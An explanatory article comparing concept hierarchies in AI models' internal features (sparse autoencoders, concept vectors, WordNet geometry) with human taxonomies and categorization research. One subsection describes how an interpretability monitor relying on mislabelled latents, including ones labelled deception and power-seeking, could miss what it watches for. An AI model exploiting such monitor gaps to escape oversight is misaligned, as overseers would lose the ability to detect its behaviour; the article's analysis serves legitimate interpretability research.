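# Do the concept hierarchies found inside AI models match human taxonomies?

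## What is compared when a model's features are set against a human taxonomy?

A taxonomy orders concepts by the relation "is a kind of". An owl is a kind of bird, and a bird is a kind of animal. Biologists, lexicographers and mathematicians all have taxonomies of their subjects. Neural networks, the systems behind chatbots and image recognisers, mostly learn from examples without being given such an order. But interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute internally, have found properties inside them that seem to be ordered by generality in much the same way. Whether the two orders agree depends on how we define the model's order and which aspect of the human order we look for in it.

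### Activations and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a vector, or list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, for each token. This vector is called the activation, and later layers use it in their computations. Image models compute similar vectors for patches of a picture.

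The obvious way to read an activation is number by number, treating each "neuron" as a unit with a meaning. It mostly fails. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore tend to look for directions instead. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the numbers at once, and the extent of an activation along it measures how strongly some property is present. On the simplest account an activation h is a weighted sum:

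h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

Each w is the direction of one feature, meaning a property of the input that the model represents, such as being in French or mentioning a dog. Each f is the strength of that feature on the current input.

A space of m dimensions can hold at most m mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model could plausibly use far more features than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated that small networks can represent the extra features by letting features share dimensions, which is called superposition, but it left open how much of this carries over to real networks. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which three features are represented by three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own direction and −½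 along each of the others. Replacing the negative readings with zero recovers all three strengths exactly, from only two numbers. But if all three features are equally active, their vectors cancel, and the result is the same as for an input with none of them.

Superposition of this kind works as long as few features are active together, a condition called sparsity. A parent concept and its child fit this condition poorly, because "animal" is present every time "bird" is.

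### The sparse autoencoder

Nobody knows the directions of a trained model in advance. The most common tool for estimating them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. In the notation of Shi and colleagues it has two steps:

z = ReLU(Uh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The encoder, on the first line, multiplies the activation h by a matrix U, adds a bias b, and applies the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero. The result z has one number for each dictionary entry, or latent, and most of these numbers are zero on any given input. Each column of D is the direction of one latent. The decoder, on the second line, weights these directions by z, sums them, and adds a constant c to get ĥ, the reconstruction of the activation.

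Training adjusts U, D and the biases to make the following loss small, averaged over a great many activations:

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The squared error measures what the reconstruction has lost. The other term, the L1 penalty, grows in proportion to the total activity of the latents, and λ sets its weight. Without this penalty, a dictionary with more entries than the activation has dimensions could rebuild h perfectly in countless ways, most of them meaningless. A high λ gives few active latents and a rougher reconstruction. The columns of D have length one because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every z and lengthening the columns to compensate. A common variant, TopK, keeps only the k largest entries of z on each input instead of selecting latents with a ReLU and a penalty.

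The loss has no term that refers to birds or animals, or to any relation between latents. A person or a language model describes each latent afterwards, based on the inputs on which it is most active. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and studied how well the description "Arabic script" fit one latent. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. In a handful of random examples, however, the latent was inactive on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different Arabic latent was active instead.

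Bricken and colleagues called the entries of their dictionary "features". Later work, including that of Shi and colleagues, often calls them "latents" because the method is supposed to establish that the entries correspond to the model's own features. The distinction matters a great deal when studying hierarchies.

### What a match could preserve

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, use a taxonomy small enough to keep in one's head:

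```
organism
├── animal
│   ├── bird
│   └── fish
└── plant
    ├── flower
    └── tree
```

Each parent-child link in a taxonomy is a logical claim. *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings* (2026) defines P as a parent of C if, for every thing v, C(v) implies P(v). For example, every bird is an animal. Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, also describes the hierarchy in terms of attributes. An eagle has all the attributes of a bird and some further ones, so the set of instances shrinks and the list of attributes grows as one moves down a taxonomy.

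A model could reproduce part of such a structure. It might preserve the grouping, with bird and fish on one side and flower and tree on the other. It might preserve distance, the number of lines between two concepts, which is 1 from bird to animal, 2 from bird to fish, 3 from bird to plant and 4 from bird to flower. It might preserve the level of generality, with animal and plant equally broad and both broader than bird. It might also preserve the direction of inclusion, meaning that all birds are animals but not all animals are birds.

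Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for another. Bird is two steps from both fish and organism, so we can't tell a sibling from a grandparent by distance alone. Redrawing the tree with bird at the top would leave every distance the same but make animal a kind of bird. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) distinguishes the symmetric part of a hierarchy (how close two concepts are, regardless of order) from the asymmetric part (which of the two includes the other).

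In a tree, distance and level of generality together determine whether one concept contains another. Level alone is not enough either, since plant is more general than bird but does not contain it. A more general concept contains another exactly when the number of steps between them equals the difference in their levels. Organism contains bird because it is two steps away and two levels higher, whereas plant is three steps away but only one level higher. A study that finds the right distances has shown something real, but a claim that the model "has the hierarchy" also needs an asymmetric measurement, such as level of generality.

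In a dictionary, inclusion depends on which latents are active together. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, require that a parent be active whenever its child is, that the child be more specific than the parent, and that children of the same parent resemble each other. Their relation is looser than "is a kind of", because it also allows "tennis racket" under "tennis", and a racket is an aspect of tennis rather than a kind of it. A dictionary can therefore meet their conditions and still disagree with a strict taxonomy.

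### The yardsticks

WordNet is a lexical database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began in 1985. It groups synonyms into sets, one for each sense, and links every set of nouns to a more general one, up to a single root, "entity". It has roughly 120,000 sets, and its biological branches are up to fifteen layers deep. Nava and Wyart use WordNet as their working definition of "is a kind of", and Xiong uses it as the target when testing whether a model's representations give the right order of inclusion.

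ImageNet, the usual benchmark for image models, is a collection of more than fourteen million photographs sorted under WordNet's noun sets. Its best-known subset has 1,000 classes, including many dog breeds, and the class tree consists of these classes and their WordNet ancestors. Because ImageNet inherits WordNet's choices, including the debatable ones, a model's agreement with both is weaker evidence than two independent confirmations.

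Gangloff built an inclusion graph of 101 mathematical structures, such as group, ring and metric space. An edge leads from a narrower definition to a broader one when everything that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, unless a chain of other edges already implies this. The definitions determine each inclusion, so there is little room for dispute. The graph is not a tree, because 22 of the structures have more than one parent. Field, for example, has edges to both integral domain and division ring.

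### Where a mismatch can arise

Comparing a dictionary's latents with WordNet involves the human taxonomy, the structure in the model's activations and the structure in the dictionary. If the latents do not line up with WordNet, the mismatch may come from any of the three, so it alone does not show that the model categorizes the world differently from people.

When a model's features don't match a taxonomy, the taxonomy may be at fault. If WordNet separates two concepts that ordinary speakers treat as one, there is no reason to expect a model trained on their writing to separate them.

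The model may also really differ from the human taxonomy. It may lack a concept, or represent two concepts as one because they nearly always occur together. Shi and colleagues point out that if the model merges two concepts, a dictionary with a single latent for both would disagree with the human list but describe the model correctly. Calling that latent an error requires evidence about the activations that does not come from the dictionary.

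The dictionary may also have structure of its own that is absent from the data. Shi and colleagues' survey describes an experiment by Makelov and co-workers on artificial data with exactly two underlying features, a mixture of two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents achieved a lower loss than the best possible dictionary of two, over a wide range of penalty weights. Reading the larger dictionary as a map of the data would suggest hundreds of fine subdivisions that don't exist. Training can also hide real structure by leaving a parent latent inactive where a child latent is active, which researchers call absorption. These problems can occur even when the latents have sensible descriptions. In another control that the survey reports, the dictionary's directions stayed frozen at random values, yet a language model working from descriptions of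 the latents predicted their activity almost as well as for a trained dictionary (0.87 against 0.90).

A dictionary can produce agreement with a human taxonomy as easily as disagreement. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) attach a small dictionary to each latent of a general one and run it only when that latent is active. A latent for "corgi" can then be active only if the latent for "dog" above it is. The architecture guarantees this inclusion whatever the model does, so the open question is which concepts the latents learn to represent. In one of their examples, a general latent for marriage has "engagement" and "divorce" beneath it, which are related topics, though a divorce is not a kind of marriage.

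Some experiments don't use dictionaries. Some of these estimate a concept vector from labelled examples. Gangloff, for instance, takes the mean activation on texts about a concept and subtracts the average of such means over all concepts. Others train a probe, a simple classifier that detects a named concept from activations. Both methods remove the dictionary as a source of error, but a probe may detect a property that the model never uses, and neither method can find a category that nobody thought to name.

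### Why an overseer cares

An overseer is a person or an automated monitor that reads a model's internals to learn what the model is representing. Watching a single latent for activity is among the uses that Bricken and colleagues proposed for dictionaries in 2023. An overseer who sets an alarm for a latent labelled "animal" will expect it to sound for owls and trout, and will take silence to mean that no animal is present. This is an assumption about the direction of inclusion, namely that anything that is an owl or a trout also activates the "animal" latent. If owls have a latent of their own and the "animal" latent is inactive for them, the alarm misses every owl, even though the examples used to label the latent look correct. If the latent responds only to mammals, its level of generality is wrong, and the alarm misses fish as well. A distorted distance, with bird a little too close to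 plant, might do no harm. The remedy also depends on the source of the mismatch. A better dictionary would help if the present one failed to capture the model's grouping of owls with animals, but not if the model never grouped them that way. Researchers have described latents in a dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, as responding to deception and power-seeking, and an overseer who relied on those labels would be making the same assumptions.

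## How reliable is a human taxonomy as the standard?

WordNet and the ImageNet class tree give every "is a kind of" link the same status, so the step from Granny Smith to apple counts the same as the step from apple to fruit. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people categorize things, and their results fit a uniform tree rather poorly.

### The basic level

People who see a picture of an apple usually call it an apple, not a fruit or a Granny Smith. In *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) called this middle level the basic level and explained it by how properties cluster in the world. Creatures with feathers, for example, usually have wings too. The cue validity of a property for a category is the probability that something with the property belongs to the category. A category's total cue validity is the sum of these probabilities for all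 the properties its members share. The total is higher for "chair" than for "furniture" or "kitchen chair". Furniture has a low total because chairs, tables and lamps share hardly any properties. Kitchen chairs share many, but other chairs have most of the same properties, so each property is only a weak sign that something is a kitchen chair in particular.

To test this, Rosch and her co-workers asked 200 students to list the attributes of 90 objects from nine taxonomies. Each taxonomy had one general term, three middle terms and six specific ones. Twenty students saw each term, and an attribute counted if at least six of them wrote it down. Seven judges then corrected the lists, changing an entry only when they all agreed. Five of the nine taxonomies came out as follows, with averages for the middle and specific terms:

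| Taxonomy | General term | Middle terms | Specific terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture (chair, kitchen chair) | 0 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| Fruit (apple, McIntosh apple) | 3 | 8.3 | 9.5 |
| Tool (hammer, claw hammer) | 3 | 8.7 | 9.2 |
| Tree (oak, white oak) | 10 | 11.0 | 11.5 |
| Bird (eagle, bald eagle) | 14 | 16.0 | 16.5 |

Going from furniture to chairs, tables and lamps adds seven attributes, and going from those to more specific kinds adds less than one. Trees and birds show no such jump, because the general category already has most of the attributes. In this respect "bird" is therefore like "chair", although it was chosen as the counterpart of "furniture". The movements people make when using things showed a similar pattern for the man-made objects and fruit. Students' descriptions of how they would use furniture had one movement in common, compared with an average of 11.7 for chairs, tables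 and lamps.

The ethnobiologist Brent Berlin had argued that the first plant names to appear in a language refer to the level of oak and maple, and Rosch and colleagues expected to find the basic level for living things there. For their Californian students, it was instead one step higher, at "tree". The researchers wondered whether an expert on fish would have listed enough attributes for trout and salmon to move the basic level down. Tanaka and Taylor (1991) later found something similar. In their own field, experts used specific names as often as basic ones and categorized objects at the specific level just as fast. So the level that matters most depends on who is using the taxonomy.

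Hollink, Bilgin and van Ossenbruggen (2020), in *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?*, tried to find the basic level in WordNet automatically. Two of them labelled all 518 noun sets under "hand tool", "edible fruit" and "musical instrument" as basic or not. They agreed on 453 sets, for a kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers then trained a classifier to predict the agreed labels from nine properties, including a set's depth in WordNet, the length of its definition and the frequency of its words in books. They scored the classifier by balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on basic and non-basic sets, so guessing gives 0.5.

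Within fruit, the classifier reached a median score of 0.95. When trained on two domains and tested on the third, it scored only 0.62 to 0.69. Dividing depth and the other structural properties by their average in each domain raised the score to 0.84 for tools and 0.82 for fruit, but only to 0.68 for music. Apparently a given depth in WordNet doesn't mean the same thing in every branch. So in any study that uses WordNet depth to measure generality, a model could order concepts much as people do and still correlate poorly with depth.

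The classifier did little better than chance on the 65 disputed sets (kappa 0.12 against one annotator's labels). In one of these sets, one annotator marked "berry" as basic, while the other chose "strawberry" and "blackberry".

### Typical and doubtful members

Members of a category also differ in how well they represent it. Most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Rosch and Mervis explained this by family resemblance: typical members share many attributes with the rest of their category and few with members of other categories.

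This is compatible with a strict taxonomy, because an untypical bird is still a bird. Items at the edge of a category are harder to classify. In *Natural categories* (1978), McCloskey and Glucksberg had thirty students judge 540 pairs such as "apple, fruit" in two separate sessions. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not. On items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, they disagreed with each other and often with their own earlier answers. WordNet has to list bookends either under furniture or elsewhere. A model that differs from WordNet on such an item may differ no more than another person would.

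### Judgements that do not fit a tree

A taxonomy also requires inclusion to be transitive, meaning that if every A is a B and every B is a C, then every A is a C. James Hampton showed in 1982 that people's judgements can violate this. They accept that a car seat is a chair and that a chair is furniture, but not that a car seat is furniture. One explanation is that they judge each pair by resemblance, and a car seat resembles a chair in ways that have little to do with what makes a chair furniture. A model trained on people's writing might well learn the same pattern, which would be an error when measured against WordNet because WordNet's hierarchy is transitive by construction.

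Categories can also cut across each other. Brian Ross and Gregory Murphy (1999) found that people sort foods both by kind, such as breads and meats, and by occasion, such as breakfast foods and snacks. People tend to use kind to judge what a food is made of and occasion to judge when someone would eat it. Rosch and colleagues had earlier avoided this problem by leaving out "food", because it cut across so many other taxonomies, and by keeping an object only if five judges independently gave it the same single parent. Their experiments therefore cover the parts of human knowledge that are most like a tree.

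McClelland, Sadeghi and Saxe, in *A Critique of Pure Hierarchy*, argue that a tree can look convincing even when the data are not hierarchical. Hierarchical clustering, the standard way of drawing one, joins the most similar items first and goes on merging groups until a single group remains. It produces a tree from any data at all. Their example has two mammals and two birds, with one predator in each class. Suppose the animals are a cat, a deer, a hawk and a pigeon, and let 1 mean that an animal has a property and −1 that it lacks it:

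| | fur | four legs | wings | feathers | predator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| deer | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| hawk | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| pigeon | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The similarity of two animals is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of their rows. Cat and deer score 3, and so do hawk and pigeon. Between the classes, the two predators (cat and hawk) and the two prey animals (deer and pigeon) each score −3, while the mixed pairs (cat and pigeon, deer and hawk) each score −5. Clustering joins the mammals, then the birds, and then the two groups at their average similarity of −4.

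A second table replaces the predator column with two others. "Has paws" is 1 for the cat, −1 for the deer and 0 for both birds. "Flies home" is 1 for the pigeon, −1 for the hawk and 0 for both mammals. Each new property subdivides only one class, as in a real taxonomy. Cat and deer still score 3, as do hawk and pigeon, and every mammal now scores −4 with every bird. Clustering by average similarity gives exactly the same tree for both tables, including the heights of the branches, even though the cat is more like the hawk than like the pigeon in the first table and equally like both in the second.

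Singular value decomposition (SVD) can tell the two cases apart. It writes a table as a sum of layers:

table = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each layer, u gives every animal a position on one dimension, v gives every property a weight on it, and s is the strength of the dimension. The first table needs two layers:

- s = 4, u = (½, ½, −½, −½), v = (½, ½, −½, −½, 0)
- s = 2, u = (½, −½, ½, −½), v = (0, 0, 0, 0, 1)

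The first layer separates mammals from birds. The second separates predators from prey in both classes, so it cuts across the first. The second table needs three layers: the same mammal-bird layer, one that separates cat from deer and is zero for the birds, and one that separates hawk from pigeon and is zero for the mammals. The last two are equally strong (√2), so the method can mix them, but any mixture still takes two layers. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) also uses the positions in u to define typicality. By this definition, all four animals are equally typical of their class, while a bat, which has fur and wings, would be nearer the middle and so less typical.

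Some evidence supports the tree. In one kind of experiment, people learn that horses, for instance, have a certain enzyme, and then rate how likely other animals are to have it. Charles Kemp and Joshua Tenenbaum found that a tree fitted existing data from such experiments better than the other structures they tried. Jeremy Glick then ran this kind of task with animals that included the rat, the fox and the weasel, and the ratings departed from the tree's predictions. A weasel resembles both small mammals like the rat and predators like the fox, but a tree can put it close to only one of these groups. Glick also collected similarity judgements for 100 mammals, birds and fish, and people rated a mammal and a bird as more alike if they matched in size or ferocity.

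McClelland and colleagues applied a method related to SVD, limited to three properties per dimension, to people's ratings of 50 mammals on 85 properties. The first four dimensions separated aquatic from land animals, predators from prey, large from small, and primates from the rest. Kemp and Tenenbaum's tree groups the aquatic animals and the primates, but it largely misses predation and size. The killer whale and the blue whale, for example, are close on the aquatic dimension but far apart on predation. One weakness of the method is that its dimensions reflect correlations rather than definitions. The primate dimension combines having hands with living in trees, so other tree-dwelling animals score fairly high on it. Still, the ratings reflect what people believe about animals, and a single tree leaves out much of what they believe.

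### Human and model categories compared

Researchers can avoid relying on WordNet by comparing models directly with the psychological data. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitized the ratings from two of Rosch's studies and from McCloskey and Glucksberg's, for a total of 1,049 items in 34 categories. They took vectors for these items from more than 40 openly available models with up to 72 billion parameters. Some vectors were static embeddings, which are the fixed vectors assigned to tokens before a model's first layer, and others were activations from later layers.

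To test whether the vectors reflect category membership, the researchers grouped them into as many clusters as there were human categories. They scored the match by adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for one no better than chance. The main text gives an average of about 0.45 for static embeddings and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, a 2018 language model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, equal to or higher than the scores of models a hundred times its size.

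The static figure is doubtful. An appendix table lists BERT-large between 0.16 and 0.27 on the three datasets and Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger model, below 0.04. The neighbouring column, for normalized mutual information, includes negative values. That measure cannot be negative, so the two columns may be swapped. The values in both columns are far below 0.45. The test also covers only one level at a time, so it can show that a model groups robins with sparrows, but not that it places birds under animals.

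For typicality, Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's vector was to the vector of its category name, and compared this ranking with people's. They used Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for the same order and 0 for no relation. The results for static embeddings on the three datasets included these:

| Model | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
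| Word2Vec (word vectors from 2013) | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Most models of the kind behind chatbots stayed below 0.2. In the layer that grouped items best, BERT-large fell to between −0.12 and 0.15.

Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress concepts and lose nuance that people keep. Part of their evidence is a score, where lower is better, that is the sum of the information needed to specify the clusters and the spread of the vectors within them. Clusters made from the models' vectors scored better than human categories. But one would expect this, because the clustering method chooses clusters that keep the spread small, while people formed their categories without seeing the vectors.

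A weak correlation between vectors also doesn't mean that the model has no information about typicality. Misra, Ettinger and Rayz had already found in *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (2021) that typicality moderately influences how models assess statements about categories. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) reports that, in nearly all the categories tested, a model gives the category name a higher probability when the item in the prompt is more typical.

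Models' answers can favour typical examples even more than people's do. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compares one-word answers from 105 models with the first answers people give. When asked for a tree, models answered "oak" 95% of the time, compared with 31% for people. When asked for a fruit, 14% of people said "orange", but only 3 of 828 model answers were "orange". The size of the gap is uncertain because the procedures differed and the 20 shared categories lean towards ones with an obvious best example. But models that were insensitive to typicality would be expected to favour typical examples less than people do.

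*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) repeated the comparison with sets of active SAE latents, treating two words as similar if they activated many of the same latents. In many settings, the best grouping score was lower than the best score for embeddings, even though one might expect a dictionary to bring out human categories more clearly than raw vectors do. The correlations with typicality were around zero in most categories.

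They also tested whether a more specific phrase keeps the latents of the general one. A yellow shovel is a shovel, so "yellow shovel" should activate the latents for "shovel" plus some for "yellow". But adding one to five adjectives to a noun typically switched off 20% to 60% of the latents that were active on the noun alone. So the overlap between two sets of latents is a poor guide to whether one concept includes the other, even when no human would dispute that it does.

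### What a mismatch with WordNet can show

A mismatch is most informative on clear cases. Everyone agrees that an owl is a bird, so if a model's activations, measured in several ways, failed to place owls among birds, the model would differ from people and not just from WordNet. For unclear cases, such as bookends or berries, it makes sense to compare the model's mismatches with how often people disagree among themselves. Gangloff's mathematical graph has no unclear cases.

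Missing levels are weaker evidence of a mismatch. WordNet puts "vertebrate" and "chordate" between "bird" and "animal", but a model that skipped "chordate" would match how most English speakers classify animals better than WordNet does. Plisiecki (2026), in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, suggests checking whether a model's similarities follow human typicality ratings more closely at the basic level than above or below it. This test requires data beyond WordNet.

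Similarities that fall outside the taxonomy's tree are even weaker evidence that a model differs from people. If a model represents hawks and cats as alike because both hunt, it departs from the tree, but so do people. A comparison that first turns the model's similarities into a tree would miss this departure, as the example of the four animals shows, and could report a perfect match.

People sometimes use a word more narrowly than its definition in a taxonomy. Rosch and colleagues left out "animal" as a general term because English speakers often use it to mean "mammal". An "animal" latent that is active on dogs and horses but not on trout would match that everyday usage but not WordNet.

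## Does the geometry of word categories in language models follow WordNet?

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) propose a geometric rule that covers both the grouping of categories and their levels. They derive the angles that the vectors of a category and its subcategories should form, and find that measurements of 957 WordNet categories in Gemma-2B, a small open language model, fit the rule closely. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object that meaningless categories fit it too. The dispute is over how much of the pattern comes from the trained model rather than the method.

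### Unembedding vectors and the choice of angles

A language model's last step turns an activation into probabilities for the next token. Let λ be the activation in the final layer at the end of the text so far. Every token y in the vocabulary has a fixed vector γ(y) of the same dimension, its unembedding vector. The dot product λ·γ(y) is the token's score, or logit, and the model converts the logits into probabilities:

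P(y | text) = exp(λ·γ(y)) / (sum of exp(λ·γ(y′)) over all tokens y′)

For any two tokens, the denominator cancels, so the logarithm of their odds is λ·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)). Adding a vector v to λ therefore changes the log odds by v·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)) for any text.

Gemma-2B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, each with a 2,048-dimensional unembedding vector. These vectors do not depend on context, so a word like "bat" has the same vector whether it means the animal or the club.

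The angles between these vectors have no meaning on their own. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that training constrains only the probabilities, and many different sets of vectors produce the same probabilities. For example, if two tokens have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and λ is (2, 3), the logits are 2 and 3. If the token vectors become (1, 0) and (1, 1), and λ becomes (2, 1), the logits are still 2 and 3, but the angle between the tokens falls from 90 to 45 degrees. With these new token vectors, the logits stay the same for every λ if we subtract its first entry from its second.

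Park, Choe and Veitch use meaning to choose among these possibilities. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary independently of the other. For example, language and sex are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. Switching from English to French and switching from English to Russian are not causally separable. A causal inner product defines angles so that causally separable concepts are at right angles.

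Finding one directly would require vectors for a very large number of concepts. The researchers instead assume that for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, knowing that it is French tells us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads them to whitening:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − mean of γ)

Here Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. After whitening, the vocabulary has equal variance in every direction. A matching change to λ keeps the model's probabilities the same. The assumption leaves one positive number per dimension of the inner product undetermined. Park, Choe and Veitch set all these numbers to one and say they have no principle for this choice.

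If a causal inner product exists, it makes the vector that shifts a context from male to female parallel to the difference between the token vectors for "queen" and "king". The same directions can therefore be used to read concepts from words and to change what the model predicts.

### A vector for "is an animal"

Park and colleagues define an attribute by the set of tokens that have it, because "animal", unlike "male", has no natural opposite. "Bird" is subordinate to "animal" if every token in the bird set is also in the animal set, which applies a taxonomy's inclusion relation to words.

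They then require two things of a vector ℓ that represents "animal". Adding any positive multiple of ℓ to the context must make animal words more probable, and it must not change any concept that is separable from "animal" or subordinate to it. In particular, the odds of a bird against a mammal must stay the same, since otherwise ℓ would represent a blend of "animal" and "bird" or "mammal".

The condition has a strong consequence. Adding ℓ changes the log odds of "cat" against "dog" by ℓ·(g(cat) − g(dog)). Both words are animals, so this must be zero, and "cat" and "dog" must have the same dot product with ℓ. The same argument applies to any two words that are not animals. With a suitable choice of origin, and ℓ scaled to length one, we get:

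- ℓ·g(y) = b for every animal word y, where b is positive
- ℓ·g(y) = 0 for every other word

On this account, a penguin is exactly as much a bird as a robin is, so no bird is more typical than another. Park and colleagues expect the dot products in trained models to scatter narrowly around b and zero rather than match them exactly.

The number b also gives the vector a natural length, so from here on, ℓ_animal means the direction ℓ multiplied by b. Lengths matter because the theorem concerns sums and differences of concept vectors, which depend on length as well as direction.

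### Hierarchical orthogonality

The theorem states that if such vectors exist, they stand at right angles in the following ways, with ⊥ for "is perpendicular to":

- (a) ℓ_animal ⊥ ℓ_bird − ℓ_animal
- (b) ℓ_animal ⊥ ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal
- (c) ℓ_animal − ℓ_plant ⊥ ℓ_bird − ℓ_mammal
- (d) ℓ_animal − ℓ_organism ⊥ ℓ_bird − ℓ_animal

The idea behind (a) is that ℓ_bird − ℓ_animal separates birds from other animals. In the whitened space, the vector for a contrast is parallel to the difference between the words it contrasts, such as g(owl) − g(cat). Owls and cats are both animals, so g(owl) and g(cat) have the same dot product with ℓ_animal. Their difference is therefore perpendicular to ℓ_animal, which gives (a). Subtracting (a) for mammals from (a) for birds gives (b). Neither birds nor mammals are plants, so ℓ_plant is also perpendicular to the difference between their vectors, which gives (c).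 For (d), Park and colleagues apply Pythagoras' theorem to the lengths that (a) implies.

A small example satisfies the conditions that involve these four concepts:

- organism = (1, 0, 0, 0)
- animal = (1, 1, 0, 0)
- bird = (1, 1, 1, 0)
- mammal = (1, 1, 0, 1)

Each child category's vector is its parent's vector plus a new perpendicular piece. Bird and mammal have a cosine of 2/3 because they share the animal part. (The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.) The dot product of animal with bird − animal is 0, but the dot product of bird with animal − bird is −1. In principle, then, hierarchical orthogonality can show which category includes the other, as well as how close they are.

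Park and colleagues infer from this structure that a sparse autoencoder's latents for animal, mammal and bird would point in similar directions and could be hard to tell apart. Latents for animal, mammal − animal and bird − animal would be clearly distinct.

A set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, corresponds to a polytope, a solid shape with one concept vector at each corner. If the model can set the probabilities of the alternatives freely, the shape is a simplex, which is a triangle for three alternatives and a tetrahedron for four. If three vectors lay on a single line, moving along it could not raise the probability of one alternative without changing the odds between the other two. By (b), the shape formed by the kinds of animal is perpendicular to the animal vector.

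### The tests on WordNet

For each WordNet synonym set, or synset, Park and colleagues collected the words in it and in all the synsets below it, along with plurals, verb tenses and capitalized forms. They kept synsets with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun synsets and 364 verb synsets. If a synset had only one child, they merged the two, and if it had several parents, they used only one, so they tested a tree taken from WordNet rather than the full graph.

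They estimated each concept vector by a form of linear discriminant analysis. If m is the mean of the whitened vectors of a category's words and C is their covariance, then

u = C⁺m / ‖C⁺m‖

ℓ = (u·m) u

where C⁺ is a generalized inverse of C. Multiplying by C⁺ plays down the directions in which the category's words differ from each other and so emphasizes what they have in common. A plain mean also worked as an estimate, but the words' projections onto it were more scattered.

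To check that the vectors generalize, the researchers fitted them on 70% of each category's words and projected the other 30% onto them. They scaled the projections so that the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words. For most categories, the held-out words averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. As a control, they shuffled the vocabulary, giving each word another word's vector, and the held-out average fell to about 0. This is good evidence that words in the same WordNet category share a direction in the model, but it doesn't test the relations between categories.

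Park and colleagues plotted the cosine between every pair of noun concepts beside a map of their distances in WordNet. The two maps looked alike, with high cosines between parents and children and between siblings such as bird and mammal. In the shuffled version, parents and children were still similar because the parent's word list contains the child's. Siblings, whose lists mostly do not overlap, were nearly perpendicular, so their similarity in the original must come from the trained vectors. This supports a match in distance but doesn't show which concept includes which.

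Park and colleagues also calculated what happens when one adds a parent contrast to the context. They measured the change in log odds for pairs of words that differ on the parent contrast and for pairs that differ on a child contrast. The theory predicts a large change for the parent pairs and none for the child pairs. The means and standard deviations were:

| Contrast added | Change for its own word pairs | Child contrast | Change for child word pairs |
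|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The averages match the prediction, but the standard deviations in the last column are considerable. A shift of 1.22 changes the odds between a given mammal and a given reptile more than threefold, whereas the definition allows no change for any pair. The results are also not an independent test of the model's behaviour. The change in log odds is the same for every text, so it can be calculated from the token vectors alone, and the researchers estimated these concept vectors from all the words instead of holding some out.

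Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) note in later work from the same group, *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, that the log odds between two words can stay fixed while the probabilities of both change, because other words gain or lose probability. In one example, they steered Gemma-3-4B from plain verbs to third-person verbs after a text ending in "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Adding the steering vector to the activation moved a good deal of probability to the unrelated word "to" along the way. Their alternative, which moves the probability-weighted average of the unembedding vectors instead of the activation, disturbed other words less. They conclude that a flat geometry, in which one adds vectors to activations, cannot capture all of the semantic structure.

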